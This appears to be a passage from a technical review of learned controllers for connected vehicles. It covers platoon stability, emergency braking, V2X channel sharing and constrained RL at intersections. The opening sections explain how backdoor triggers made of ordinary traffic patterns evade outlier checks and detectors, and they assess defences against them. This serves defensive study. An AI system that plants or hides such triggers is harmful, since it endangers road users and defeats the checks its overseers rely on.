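Vehicle safety standards do not yet address this gap. Demontis and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 8800 as the first standard to extend safety engineering explicitly to machine-learning components in vehicles. It mainly addresses accidental failures, such as those caused by insufficient training data, and has no comparable model of a deliberate attacker.

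### A traffic pattern compared with a mark on an image

Much of the early research on backdoors concerned image recognition, where the trigger might be a mark added to the scene, such as a coloured patch or a sticker on a road sign. A defender can search for a small patch that changes the network's output wherever it appears, or cover parts of the image and see whether the output returns to normal.

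A trigger made of a speed and a gap has no part that can be removed. Each value is ordinary on its own, and real traffic varies randomly. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) calls such triggers "in-distribution". They can arise in normal operation without any change to the input. Its example is a ball in a video game with a particular position, speed and direction.

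Vyas and colleagues tested a defence in the game Breakout, where a ball knocks tiles out of a wall. The defence filters out anything unlike clean game images. It removed a white square in the corner of the screen, but not a trigger consisting of one missing tile.

The traffic triggers were similarly inconspicuous. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from a typical trigger observation to the average ordinary one, scaled by the natural spread of the data. The distance was about 9 for the crash trigger and 15 for the congestion trigger. A boundary containing 99% of ordinary observations lay at 27, so an outlier check using that boundary would have missed both.

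This check is lenient, however. If the ordinary data followed a bell curve, the boundary would be below 4. The actual boundary is much larger, probably because the data mix smooth and stop-and-go traffic, which a single average describes badly. The triggers might stand out more if a detector modelled the two kinds of traffic separately.

### Searching for a backdoor

Wang and colleagues tried two detection methods from image recognition. Spectral signatures look for a group of training samples that the network represents differently from the rest, but the trigger samples did not stand out. Activation clustering sorts the network's internal outputs into two groups and measures how clearly they separate. The separation score was 0.75 for the data with triggers and 0.74 for the clean data, too close to reveal tampering. Both methods also need the tampered training data, which the buyer of a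 finished policy may never receive.

Vyas and colleagues had more success with internal outputs. They trained detectors only on clean games, and the best caught up to 92% of games containing the trigger, with false alarms in 3% of clean games. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier failure, because the networks, triggers and detectors all differed. But nobody has shown that the method works on a traffic controller. At the same false alarm rate, a car that handed control to its driver at every alarm would do so on 3% of normal trips.

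Another way to find the trigger is to try to set it off. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to search for actions by another agent that make the policy fail. The program tries sequences of actions, records how far the policy's reward falls, and uses more of its remaining trials on sequences close to the most damaging ones. It doesn't need access to the network's weights or training data.

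With up to 1,000 simulated episodes per search, the program found a working trigger in 99.7% of searches in a game with human-shaped robots and 94.6% in one with four-legged robots. In a simulated mobile phone network, where the hardest backdoors rarely responded to their triggers, it succeeded in 73.5% of searches, compared with 12.1% for an older method, PolicyCleanse, and 1.5% for random search. The program reported no triggers in clean policies, but it can miss rare triggers, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that a policy is clean.

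This is the most promising method for a controller like the one on the ring, because the search could vary the movements of the car ahead. Testers would also have to run an untampered controller or a simple braking rule through the same movements, since a sufficiently reckless driver can cause a crash with any controller. In the *Stop-and-Go* crash tests, the normal controller braked in time, so this comparison would have exposed the backdoor. The congestion trigger would be harder to find because its waves took about 25 seconds to develop, and the search would have to simulate at least that far ahead.

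### Correcting or removing it

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look for unusual choices while the policy is running. For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, they compute a drift score at each step:

drift = ½ × Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the policy gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. If "brake" normally has a probability of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.30 adds ½ × 4² = 8 to the score. After five high scores in a row, the program starts replacing about half of the policy's actions with typical actions from clean runs.

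In Breakout, the trigger cut the average score from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. SHINE, an older method that reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy, raised it to 571 but took almost seven hours in the timing tests, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. Against a backdoor designed to keep rewards looking normal, BehaviorGuard recovered all of the lost performance and SHINE recovered 72%.

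The defense would need substantial changes before it could protect a car. The simulated crash came about a second after the trigger, so waiting for five high scores might take too long. The replacement actions come from a fixed sequence that ignores the current situation, so a typical acceleration could cause a collision in traffic, whereas a badly timed move in Breakout loses points. Yu and colleagues leave continuous actions, such as acceleration, for future work and expect to need new baselines when conditions change.

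Demontis and colleagues report that retraining on clean data has proved insufficient. Tests by Yu and colleagues suggest it works worst against the kind of trigger used on the ring. In Breakout, retraining raised the score from 33 to 309. In a competitive game where the opponent's movements formed the trigger, it raised the win rate only from 18% to 28%, compared with 49% for the original policy without the trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined driving policies with triggers made of other cars' movements. It found that smoothing the recorded movements before training cut failures from 100% to 21–31% when the planted action was sudden braking, but did not reduce them when it was steering.

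*TMT* (2026) describes a more targeted kind of retraining for robots that follow spoken or written instructions using camera images. It trains a copy of the policy to take the original's normal action whether or not the trigger is present. This makes sense for a mark on an object, because the mark doesn't change the right action. But a car's correct acceleration depends on what the car ahead is doing, so copying the action from a scene without the trigger could teach the controller to ignore a car that really had slowed down. Engineers would instead need a trusted controller to supply the correct action for the triggered scene.

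According to Demontis and colleagues, researchers have evaluated very few defences for learned driving policies in driving tasks, and none on a real vehicle.

### What a safety filter would stop

A safety filter does not need to recognise the trigger, because it checks the acceleration the policy outputs against the measured gap and speeds, and applies the same limits whether the policy is sound, badly trained or tampered with. In both crash scenarios, the policy accelerates towards a slower car close ahead. A filter with accurate measurements could override this and brake.

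The low speeds on the ring leave room to do so. A car travelling at 3.8 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² stops in 2.4 metres. A half-second delay adds 1.9 metres, for a total of 4.3 metres, so the car would stop within the normal 5-metre gap even if the car ahead stopped instantly. The filter would have to intervene before the gap became too short, and its software would have to come from a source the attacker could not reach. If one supplier provides both the policy and the filter, the same person might be able to alter both.

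The filter could also help engineers find the crash backdoor. If it saved the observations each time it overrode the policy, engineers could replay them in a simulator and see that the policy accelerated where a normal policy would brake.

The congestion backdoor would leave no such record. Braking at 2.1 m/s² with space ahead does not break a rule against hitting the car in front, and a filter that brakes in response to danger cannot treat braking itself as suspicious. The filter could restrict hard braking when another car is close behind, but the simulated drivers behind were able to slow down, and their slowing spread the wave.

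Preventing needless slow driving requires a rule about traffic performance. Two examples are the speed-matching guard on the Tennessee signs and the rule that made the I-24 cruise control policies close very large gaps. On the ring, the gap rule would have been almost useless, because its threshold of at least 120 metres is more than half the track's length. A much lower threshold would interfere with the gaps the controller needs to smooth waves.

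An operator could instead monitor the traffic behind the car and switch the policy off when speeds begin to fluctuate. This would be too late to prevent the first wave, and it would not end the congestion unless the replacement also smoothed traffic, as the hand-written FollowerStopper rule did in Arizona.

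## Vehicles following one another when messages are late or lost

In a platoon, each follower keeps a short gap by adjusting its speed to the vehicle ahead. Radar measures the gap and the difference in speed, so it detects braking only after the vehicle ahead has begun to slow. A radio message reporting that vehicle's acceleration lets the follower brake at almost the same moment. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) uses these messages, while ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) relies only on the car's own sensors.

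Close following works only if disturbances shrink as they pass down the line. Suppose the lead driver briefly slows by 1 m/s. If each follower multiplies the change by 1.1, the tenth follower slows by 2.6 m/s, compared with only 0.35 m/s if the factor is 0.9. A platoon in which disturbances do not grow is called string stable. The human drivers on the Arizona ring were not string stable, so waves appeared there without any obstacle.

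At 25 m/s, a car travels 5 metres while a message is delayed by 200 ms. If the message carries a timestamp, the receiver can correct most of the error in the sender's position by assuming a steady speed, but it still learns 200 ms late that the sender has braked. If two cars brake equally hard from 25 m/s and the rear one starts 200 ms later, the gap between them shrinks by 5 metres.

Designers often assume that message delays are constant or have an upper limit. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) points out that wireless delays are random and occasionally exceed such limits, and that designing for the worst delay is overly conservative. It instead derives stability conditions from the whole distribution of delays. String stability also does not rule out a collision between two cars. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed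 Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) therefore calculates the smallest gap between cars in a platoon with string-stable settings when messages are lost during sudden braking.

### A learned policy that adjusts a linear controller

When a neural network outputs an acceleration directly, engineers have no simple formula from which to calculate whether it amplifies disturbances. Yi, Xu and Wang (2026), in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, avoid this problem by having the network choose the settings of a conventional controller. The controller, developed in Hong Kong, calculates the acceleration as

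acceleration = kₓ × gap error + kᵥ × speed difference + kₐ × acceleration of the car ahead 0.2 s ago

The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired gap, which is 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.1 seconds. The policy sets the three gains, kₓ, kᵥ and kₐ, at every time step.

At 20 m/s the desired gap is 24 metres. Suppose the actual gap is 27 metres, the car ahead is 1 m/s slower, and 0.2 seconds ago that car was braking at 1 m/s². With gains of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the controller outputs 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.3 m/s², so the following car brakes gently even though the gap is 3 metres longer than desired.

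Because the formula is linear, engineers can calculate how strongly it passes on a disturbance of any frequency. For slow disturbances and a positive kₓ, the stability condition comes to

1.21kₓ + 2.2kᵥ + 2kₐ ≥ 2

The gains in the example give 2.16, which meets the condition, but setting kᵥ to 0.4 would give 1.72, which does not. Other conditions apply to faster disturbances, and large gains can violate them.

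If the policy's gains fail, a search program tries nearby values and widens the range until it finds a set that passes. This resembles action projection, but it adjusts the gains instead of the acceleration. If the search reaches its limit without success, the car uses the original gains, even though they failed. In the tests, the gains met the conditions at every time step.

That result is weaker than a proof that the whole system is string stable. The conditions come from earlier work and apply to a controller with constant gains, a constant delay and no limits on acceleration. The policy keeps changing the gains, and switching between settings that are each stable can still amplify a disturbance. The conditions also assume that no gain is negative, but the published range for each gain is −2 to 2. A negative kₓ can satisfy the conditions numerically and still make a car speed up when it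 is already too close.

Yi and colleagues trained and tested the system on 1,286 pairs of cars recorded on Interstate 80 in California, 386 of them for testing. The simulated car replaced the recorded follower. The training algorithm, TD3, keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one, which counteracts a tendency to overestimate. The reward gives equal weight to safety, comfort and a short headway, the time gap between the cars. It does not include string stability because the search program handles that.

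In the table, the first column of figures compares the follower's accelerations with those of the car ahead, so a value below 1 means that the follower damped the disturbance. The danger score rises with how long, and how far, the time to collision stays below three seconds. (Time to collision is the time until impact if both cars keep their present speeds.)

| Controller | Acceleration relative to car ahead | Danger score | Mean squared jerk | Average headway |
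|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gains, linear controller | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.41 s |
| Learned acceleration, TD3 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.39 s |
| Learned acceleration, DDPG | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.39 s |
| CACC with fixed gains | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.44 s |
| Recorded human drivers | 1.04 | 9.13 | 0.68 | 1.65 s |

The comparison with the other TD3 policy is the most informative, since both used the same algorithm and reward. Adding the linear controller improved every measure except headway, which hardly changed. The comparison with CACC is less fair, because CACC's gains come from a 2006 design and never met the stability conditions in these tests. Engineers could choose fixed gains that meet those conditions, which would make the controller string stable without learning. Yi and colleagues did not test such a controller, so it is unclear how much the learned adjustments add.

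The learned-gains controller still amplified the disturbance in 2% of the test drives. Yi and colleagues attribute this mainly to unbalanced starting positions, such as a large initial gap that the car sped up to close.

They also simulated a platoon of ten such cars behind a leader that braked at up to 7.6 m/s². Each car passed on only a fraction of the disturbance it received, from 0.45 for the first car to 0.86 for the tenth. The ten fractions multiply to less than 0.03, so hardly any of the leader's braking reached the last car. The headway never fell below one second. But every message in these simulations arrived, and each was exactly 0.2 seconds old.

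### Emergency braking with three vehicles

String stability is about damping ordinary disturbances. In an emergency stop, a vehicle that brakes as hard as possible can be hit by the one behind. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained a policy for the middle of three vehicles. The front vehicle brakes at its limit, and the rear one does the same as soon as it receives the alert.

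In one setting, three vehicles travel 7 metres apart at 20, 18 and 20 m/s. The middle vehicle starts braking after 0.5 seconds and the rear one after 0.8. Braking at its limit of 7 m/s², the middle vehicle needs 32 metres to stop. The rear vehicle, whose limit is 6 m/s², needs 49 metres, so it would need a gap of 17 metres to avoid a collision. The middle vehicle would stop with 8 metres of unused road in front of it. It could use some of that space to brake less hard at first, which would leave the rear vehicle more room to stop.

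The study measures harm from the relative speed at impact and the vehicles' masses:

harm to one vehicle = (other vehicle's mass / combined mass) × (relative speed)²

If vehicles of 4.5 and 5.5 tonnes collide at a relative speed of 6 m/s, the harm is 19.8 to the lighter vehicle and 16.2 to the heavier one. The two harms always add up to the square of the relative speed, here 36. By this measure, two collisions at 4 m/s, with a total harm of 32, are less harmful than one at 6 m/s.

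Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg trained policies with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a reward for keeping actions varied. Their training reward penalises collisions according to the square of the relative speed, weighted for each pair of vehicles. It also penalises short gaps, a short time to collision and abrupt changes in acceleration, and adds a bonus if no vehicles collide.

They criticise worst-case control, which guarantees safety by keeping long gaps, such as the 17 metres in the example, but they did not test a controller that keeps such gaps. They compared their controller with full braking and with an earlier analytical method, which calculates the constant deceleration that causes the least total harm. The table covers 10,000 random scenarios with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s.

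| Middle vehicle's strategy | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

A collision rate near 60% is close to the best possible. If the gaps and speeds are spread evenly over their ranges, then in about 56% of the scenarios the rear vehicle needs more road to stop than the front vehicle's stopping distance and the two gaps combined, so nothing the middle vehicle does can prevent a collision.

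The learned policies do better than constant deceleration because they can vary their braking. In one scenario, with gaps of 5 metres ahead and 9 metres behind, the PPO policy first accelerated the middle vehicle towards the braking vehicle in front, which left more room behind, and then braked at full strength. This may lower total harm, but it puts the middle vehicle's passengers at risk for the benefit of others, and those passengers might reasonably object.

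The hybrid version guards against a bad policy. When the alert arrives, the middle vehicle predicts the harm from following the learned policy and from the best constant deceleration, then uses the strategy with the lower predicted harm. To test this safeguard, the team used a PPO policy whose training had not finished. Over 5,000 scenarios, the unfinished policy led to collisions in 74.7%, compared with 85.3% for constant deceleration, but its average harm was higher, at 12.2 compared with 9.9. The hybrid reduced collisions to 59.9% and average harm to 7.4, because each strategy was better in different scenarios.

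The hybrid's predicted harm can never exceed that of constant deceleration, but its actual harm can if the prediction is wrong. To make the prediction, the middle vehicle needs the other vehicles' braking limits and the time at which the rear vehicle will react. If the alert reaches the rear vehicle 0.2 seconds later than predicted, that vehicle travels another 4 metres at 20 m/s, more than half of a 7-metre gap. The simulations used known delays, so they did not test this kind of error. When the delays were longer, the learned policies still caused the least harm, although they had less time to improve on the alternatives.

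### Joining a platoon

Before a car can follow others in a platoon, it must join the platoon, which requires information about vehicles in two lanes. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a highway with one lane for platoons and another that automated cars shared with human drivers. The joining car must move in behind a platoon's last member. Every half second, its policy chooses either a lane change or one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s².

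The team compared PPO with DQN and Double DQN (DDQN), two algorithms that estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. DQN tends to overestimate these values because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. DDQN reduces this bias by using one network to select the action and another to evaluate it.

The reward gives 100 points for joining the platoon, subtracts 100 if the time to collision on joining is under two seconds, and subtracts 10,000 for a collision. PPO succeeded in more than 97.5% of attempts at every traffic level and collided in fewer than 1%. It took about 10% more decisions per attempt than the other two algorithms, whose success rates fell below 90% when the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour. Even PPO's collision rate would be unacceptable on a road.

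Yin and colleagues then removed the risk penalty from training and added a shield, which blocks a manoeuvre if the time to collision is too short. They tested this in the four scenarios with the busiest platoon lane:

| Algorithm with shield | Successful | Abandoned | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6–93.7% | 6.1–8.3% | 0.0% |
| DDQN | 95.5–97.1% | 2.8–4.3% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 2.8–5.2% | 0.0–0.1% |

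The shield turned nearly all the collisions into abandoned attempts, which is an improvement because the car can try again later. The team did not report testing the risk penalty and the shield together, although engineers could combine them.

The paper's claimed guarantee against collisions for DQN and DDQN is based on simulated collision rates that round to zero rather than on a proof. With PPO, 0.1% of attempts in the heaviest traffic still ended in a collision. Time to collision is also an incomplete test. Two cars at the same speed have an infinite time to collision even if they are 3 metres apart, so the shield would let the joining car move in just ahead of another.

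The shield also needs current data, and the simulation assumes that information about nearby vehicles arrives in time. When one of the observed positions is empty, the software fills in a default, such as a car 200 metres ahead at 100 km/h. If a real system did the same when a message was missing, both the policy and the shield would respond as if the road were clear, even if a car was there. Cruise control can make a similar error when its radar loses the car ahead.

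### Learning to share the radio channel

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) notes that safety messages can arrive late or not at all when dense traffic fills the radio channel. Vehicles can choose their own channels without a central scheduler, and several research groups have trained policies to make this choice.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such policies. Between 4 and 16 vehicles share four channels, which also carry other vehicles' traffic to a base station. Every millisecond, each vehicle picks a channel and one of four power levels, the lowest of which is effectively off. Each vehicle has 100 milliseconds to deliver a 6,360-byte message before a new one replaces it.

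The speed of transmission depends on how strong the signal is compared with noise and interference:

data rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

Each channel has a bandwidth of 1 MHz. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise and interference combined, the rate is 4 megabits per second and the message takes 13 milliseconds. If another vehicle starts to use the same channel and the signal drops to 0.3 times the noise and interference, the message takes 134 milliseconds and misses its deadline. Raising the transmission power would help this vehicle but increase the interference for others.

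The benchmark's reward adds up the data rates, with nine times as much weight on messages between vehicles as on traffic to the base station, and includes a bonus once a vehicle has delivered its message. This encourages timely delivery but does not enforce it, so a policy can score well overall while one badly placed vehicle keeps missing its deadline.

Wang, Lei and colleagues made the task harder in stages to find the main source of difficulty. Coping with many different arrangements of vehicles, including some that were not in the training data, was the hardest part and lowered scores by up to 59 percentage points, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is a strong reference solution. The positions of the vehicles alone changed which ones interfered with each other. Unfamiliar density did not cause the drop, because the test traffic had the same three densities as the training traffic.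 In the hardest task, where each vehicle also had only local information, the best method that trains a policy directly scored 42% higher than the best one that relies on action values.

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* reports that practical bottlenecks often arise in rare arrangements, where visibility and demand for the communication channel change abruptly. Training data will contain few such arrangements, which is worrying for safety messages.

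In *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) go further towards enforcing the requirements. Their policy picks one of 14 radio resources and one of three power levels every 10 milliseconds. Training imposes limits on undelivered messages and on channel load. If too many messages fail, the algorithm raises the penalty for failures in the next round of training.

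The penalty also applies to a measure of how likely neighbouring vehicles are to choose the same resource. If two neighbours each choose resource 3 with probability 0.5, they clash there a quarter of the time, and training teaches them to favour different resources. Pairs of vehicles on course to collide get more weight. When the team removed this part of the training, the policy's selection of resources collapsed.

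A filter in each vehicle can then change the policy's choice before transmission. With the filter, the system met its communication requirements under normal conditions in all five training runs. One competing method delivered more messages on average, but its filter had to make more corrections. Peng and colleagues also varied traffic density and movement to find the limits within which the system meets its requirements, so they present this as a measured result, not a guarantee for all traffic.

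More training would not fix two weaknesses in the filter. First, it relies on the choices that neighbours announce, and those announcements can be lost. Second, there are only 14 resources, so if 15 vehicles within range transmit at once, at least two have to share one.

A mobile network can also reserve capacity for vehicles. Martínez, de-la-Bandera and colleagues (2026), in *A DRL-Driven Optimization of RAN Slice Resource Partitioning for V2X SLA Compliance*, use PPO to divide a 5G network's radio capacity between vehicle messages and ordinary mobile broadband. They aim to meet the vehicles' latency and reliability requirements while taking as little capacity as possible from other users. They tested this in simulation under several traffic loads.

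### Following with missing messages

Some messages will be lost however well vehicles share the channel. Suppose a car sends ten messages a second and each has a 10% chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, three in a row will be lost about once every two minutes. In practice losses come in bunches, for instance while a truck blocks the signal, so longer interruptions are more common than they would be if losses were independent.

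Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-MARL*, trained the followers in a simulated platoon of six vehicles with both varying delays and lost messages. Each follower's policy receives the age of the latest message, calculated from its timestamp, and the follower's own last command. The policy's input therefore differs between a fresh report and an old one, even if both give the same gap.

A second network selects which vehicles' messages the follower uses at each moment, to compensate for lost messages. If the message from the car directly ahead is missing, the follower can still use those from other vehicles in the platoon. The selected vehicles were mostly ahead of the follower, but followers also made considerable use of data from vehicles behind them.

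The leader replayed a recorded drive from Interstate 80. The table gives an index of the squared errors in gap and speed, so lower values are better.

| Controller | First follower | Fifth follower |
|---|---|---|
| DCT-MARL | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| LEB-MARL (learned choice of senders, ignores link quality) | 0.103 | 0.221 |
| DEC-MARL (allows for delay, fixed set of senders) | 0.114 | 0.279 |
| DWOC (conventional optimisation) | 0.109 | 0.312 |

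DCT-MARL did best, and its advantage grew towards the back of the platoon. This is encouraging but does not establish string stability, because its error was still 20% higher for the fifth follower than for the first. The paper gives no formal guarantee and does not break down the results by the share of messages lost. The policy also has no hard limit on its actions to prevent a collision, only a penalty for gaps below a safe distance, weighted ten times as heavily as the gap and speed errors.

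The team also did not test what happens when all messages stop. Xu, Shi and colleagues list three fallbacks from earlier research: holding the last control input, estimating the missing data from past messages, and switching to ordinary ACC. They judge that these fallbacks maintain basic control when losses are mild but often cannot guarantee stability or safety when losses are heavy.

A following car can rely on the last message it received only briefly. Suppose that message reported a steady speed, and the car ahead then brakes at 6 m/s² throughout a half-second interruption. By the end, the car ahead is 3 m/s slower and 0.75 metres closer than the old data imply.

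Switching to ACC replaces the old data with radar measurements, but the follower no longer receives a direct report of the acceleration of the car ahead. For example, the Hong Kong controller, with gains of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, met the condition for slow disturbances with a total of 2.16 against the required 2. Without the acceleration term, the total drops to 1.56 and the car begins to amplify slow disturbances. With the other two gains unchanged, it would need a headway of about 1.36 seconds instead of 1.1 to meet the condition again. At 25 m/s, each car that has lost contact would need 6.5 metres more space. Each car has to slow down to open the longer gap, and this disturbs the cars behind it, which may have lost their messages too.

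## A roadside computer that directs cars through an intersection

In a platoon, each follower chooses its own acceleration, so a lost message first affects a single car. At an intersection without signals, one roadside computer can instead tell every approaching car how to drive, an approach called autonomous intersection management. *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (2022) describes the original form, in which each car reserves a time at the crossing point and the cars go through in order of arrival.

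A learned controller can command the cars' movements directly. In *Centralized Cooperation for Connected Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one for an intersection where cars can turn in any direction from any lane. It had no collisions in simulation, while learned controllers without a safety constraint had collision rates of up to 35.01%. They also compared it with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the vehicles to search for the best movements at every step. They reported that the learned controller was 67.81 times better than MPC in computation and 1.46 times better in traffic efficiency.

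The Cologne signal could choose only among phases without conflicting movements, so even a badly misled policy caused nothing worse than delay. A controller that sets each car's speed has no such protection, because it can send two cars to the same spot at the same time. Unless engineers add a separate check, the controller has to learn during training to avoid such commands.

### What the controller receives and commands

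*Constraint-Guided Behavior Transformer for Centralized Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related system from the same group. Every car within 70 metres of a simulated four-way intersection reports its position, speed, lane and intended direction. The controller takes the past second of data as input and, every 0.1 seconds, sends each car a target speed and steering angle. Onboard software converts these into throttle, braking and steering.

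The cost is 100 for a collision, and 0.6 for each time step in which two cars are too close or their time to collision is too short. The team recorded an earlier policy driving and kept the recordings whose total cost stayed below a limit as training data. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to reproduce the recorded actions. Its input includes the remaining reward and cost in each recording, so it can learn which actions precede a low cost.

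The team compared it with PPO, TD3 and VICS, a controller based on MPC:

| Controller | Collision rate, light traffic | Collision rate, dense traffic | Travel time, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on low-cost recordings | 0% | 0% | 23.3 s |
| PPO | 64.3% | 78.0% | 61.7 s |
| TD3 | 66.7% | 69.9% | 65.3 s |
| VICS | 0% | 0% | 90.4 s |

(The paper's text gives 21.9 seconds for the transformer, which doesn't change the ranking.)

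The other controllers are weak baselines. A car crossing the whole controlled area travels at most about 155 metres, so taking 90 seconds means averaging about 6 km/h, barely faster than walking. A well-tuned MPC controller should do much better. The PPO design came from earlier work with eight cars, and its reward already included a large collision penalty, so the gap doesn't show that such penalties always fail this badly.

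The absence of collisions in the test is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller will never cause one. If a controller completes n independent crossings without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 such crossings, for example, the rate could still be one in a hundred.

### A price for collisions that training adjusts

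The formal framework for such controllers is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards, and sets a limit d on the expected total:

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

subject to the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d

Here c is the cost at each step. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one number and has no place for a separate limit. The Lagrangian method gets round this by putting a price on the cost. The price, λ, is called the multiplier, and training maximises

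expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d).

After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and changes the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

Suppose each collision counts as 1, the limit is 0.01 collisions per crossing, and the latest round had 0.05. With a multiplier of 2 and a step size of 10, the new multiplier is 2 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 2.4. A collision now lowers the score by 2.4 instead of 2. Taking a tight gap that adds a 1% risk of collision must therefore save time worth at least 0.024 in reward, up from 0.02.

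If the next round has no collisions, the multiplier falls by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and after four such rounds it is back at 2. Using risky gaps then starts to increase the net reward again. Where faster driving is riskier, the method therefore pushes the collision rate towards the limit from both sides, so a limit above zero in effect permits some collisions.

The multiplier still penalizes collisions, but engineers no longer have to guess its size. Instead, they choose a tolerable collision rate, which is easier to discuss with a road authority than how much saved time would offset a collision.

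The December 2024 controller instead restricts how far the policy can change in one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities. It also identifies updates that could lead to dangerous situations and substitutes safer ones. This should make training steadier than a penalty that is adjusted only after collisions have happened. Like other cost limits, though, it constrains only the average cost.

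### What a limit on the average allows

If each car's crossing counts as one episode, an intersection with 20,000 cars a day could have 200 collisions a day and still meet a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode.

Published safety limits can permit more collisions than they appear to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) trained one central policy to set the accelerations of three cars at an intersection without signals. Each collision had a cost of 50, and the average cost per crossing was limited to 5, which allows about one collision in every ten crossings. Ordinary PPO ended with an average cost of 30, or about six collisions in every ten crossings.

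Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a collision ten seconds into an episode counts for only 0.37 of its full cost. If every collision happened then, a limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost would allow about 270 collisions in 10,000 episodes. An engineer who wants to limit the number of collisions should therefore count them without a discount.

If engineers tighten the limit enough for a public road, collisions at the permitted rate are too rare to measure in one training round. Most rounds would have no collisions even if the policy were far more dangerous than the limit allows, and the multiplier would fall after each of those rounds. Penalizing near-misses helps because near-misses occur far more often, but engineers then have to know how they relate to collisions.

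The average also depends on the traffic. Suppose half the training episodes have light traffic, with 0.002 collisions per crossing, and half have heavy traffic, with 0.018. The average is 0.01, so the policy meets the limit. At an intersection where traffic is always heavy, the same policy would have almost twice the permitted collision rate. New road layouts, wet roads or unfamiliar driving styles could raise the rate further, and the multiplier can't adjust because training has ended.

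### Policies that miss their limits

A policy can also exceed the limit in the traffic it trained on. In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single car, without a central controller, to cross a simulated intersection under deliberately difficult conditions. A cyclist may run the red light, another car follows one metre behind, and a third drives alongside. Each collision has a cost of 50, and the cost limit is 0.1 for each of the three road users. Without discounting, this allows one collision with each of them per 500 crossings, or a total collision rate of 0.6%.

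| Training method | Crossings with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without cost limits | 44.0% | 14.2 km/h |
| CPO, which restricts each policy update | 34.3% | 11.0 km/h |
| PPO with Lagrangian limits | 23.0% | 11.2 km/h |
| The same with GradS, which drops conflicting updates | 46.0% | 12.8 km/h |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0% | 13.3 km/h |

The Lagrangian limits roughly halved PPO's collision rate, but it was still 38 times the permitted level. Even the best method exceeded the limits by a factor of 15.

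One reason is that the limits conflict. If the cyclist cuts in, braking reduces the risk of hitting the cyclist but increases the risk of being hit from behind. The changes each limit makes to the network can then partly cancel, so the policy learns neither response well. BAP-SRL gives each limit a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the limit's multiplier and the immediate danger. Its built-in priorities favour the cyclist, so with multipliers of 1 and no immediate danger, the weight is 0.5 for the cyclist and about 0.12 for the car behind. BAP-SRL produced the jerkiest driving of the methods compared.

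Training may also have been too short to bring the rates down. The multipliers start at 0.001, so at first the cost limits add only 0.05 to the penalty for a collision, and the published settings allow just 20 rounds to raise them. Or perhaps no policy could meet the limits, since a car with another car one metre behind it may have no safe way to avoid a cyclist. In that case the multipliers would keep rising without bringing the cost below the limit.

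The algorithm can produce a policy that violates the limits without reporting an error, so engineers have to measure the collision rate afterwards, in traffic that resembles the intended site.

### Where an average is enough

Defenders of cost limits can reply that many requirements are about averages. A city may want the mean delay on a side road to stay below 40 seconds but accept that one driver waits for 60. The same applies to passenger comfort and, with more reservations, to near-misses.

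Lagrangian training suits traffic signals because an occasional extra switch does little harm. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, use it to limit skipped phases and the length of greens. *Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* uses it to discourage inappropriate and frequent switching in a signal trained to reduce passengers' delay.

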